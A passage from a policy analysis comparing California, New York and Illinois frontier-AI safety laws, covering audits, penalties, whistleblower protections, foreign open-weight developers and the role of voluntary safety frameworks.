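The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement or hasn't paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and doesn't cover the model's safety. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting or publication requirements. The office could ask for results from adversarial fine-tuning, but it isn't required to.

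Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ban on unsafe deployment | None | None in the final text | None |
| Changes to a framework | Published justification within 30 days | The same | The same |
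| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Specific protection for AI employees who report dangers | Yes | Removed by the amendment | Yes |

The audit would fill an important gap, because outsiders otherwise see only what a company publishes. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed gives auditors access to unredacted documents. It forbids any financial interest between auditor and company, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must describe material deviations from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

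An auditor could discover that a company had ignored a failed fine-tuning test. But an annual audit may take place months after the weights are public, so it would mainly discourage the company from breaking its rule next time. The auditor also checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough, so a company that promised to withhold a model only in extreme circumstances could pass every year.

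Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and argues that the three laws effectively create a national standard. That standard could be short-lived, because in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The White House accord

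The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no penalty under the accord itself. But if a developer covered by SB 53 falsely claimed to follow the accord, the claim might count as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The accord does not bind companies that don't join, including foreign ones.

### Developers outside the United States

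A Chinese company that posts weights online makes them available to people in California and New York, but neither state's law would apply to it unless it had trained a model above the computing threshold. A start-up that had done so, but had revenue of $500 million or less, would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish or follow a framework. A large group such as Alibaba would easily exceed the revenue threshold, so it would have to do that too.

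New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Since deploying includes making a model available for copying, the state could argue that offering a download to New Yorkers is enough. California's law has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply outside California. A foreign developer could argue that, under this presumption, the law doesn't cover it because it published the weights elsewhere.

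A state that won in court would still have to collect the money. A company with customers or offices in the United States has a reason to pay, but one that only uploads files has little to lose by refusing. New York can also charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a missing disclosure statement, but that adds little pressure if the company has no assets within reach. For these developers, the authorities at home matter more. Mistral is overseen by the European Commission's AI Office, and companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot by the Chinese government.

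### What outside assessors can establish

Independent assessors can assess companies that the state laws don't cover, but they have no power over releases and mostly work from public documents. In the main assessments, Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contain, Zhu tracked how companies revised them, and the Future of Life Institute graded companies' wider conduct.

Their findings are good evidence that many open-weight developers have weak rules or none. The findings can't show whether a particular release broke a rule, because that requires the company's test results and a threshold clear enough to compare them with. For example, Mistral's low score in the institute's index doesn't show whether Large 4 exceeded a limit Mistral had set privately.

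Open weights let anyone with enough hardware fine-tune a model as an attacker would and compare the result with the developer's published threshold. If researchers found that a fine-tuned Muse model passed Meta's 75 per cent mark on simple hacking challenges, they could ask Meta for the harder tests that its framework requires. The model would already be public, but the findings could affect the next release.

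### Do voluntary rules still matter?

The state laws have made voluntary frameworks more important in one respect, because what a covered company writes in its framework now determines what it can be fined for. The legislators also built on existing practice. They noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

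A written rule also helps employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior that the company is breaking the law. It does not protect them if they tell the press. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who knows that a model has failed a test could use this protection before the weights are released, when a warning is most useful.

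Reputation is a weaker argument. OpenAI and Z.ai both delayed open models and told the public why, which suggests that they wanted to appear careful. But neither had a rule requiring the delay, so a company may value its reputation for caution without making a commitment. Meta was willing to drop the words "do not release" in public.

The laws may even encourage companies to promise less. A company that writes "we will withhold the weights" risks a penalty if it publishes them. If it writes "we may consider withholding the weights", it can publish them without breaking its commitment. New York's requirement to describe thresholds and mitigations "in detail" discourages such vague wording, but it doesn't require a strict rule. Because the penalties are so small, a large company might also treat a fine as a minor cost of a valuable release.

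Voluntary rules therefore matter most when they specify a test, a score and the version of the model to be tested. Meta's trigger for harder hacking tests comes close to doing this, and an employee, an auditor or a court could apply it without asking Meta what it meant. To enforce OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the attorney general would first have to prove what "sufficiently" means.
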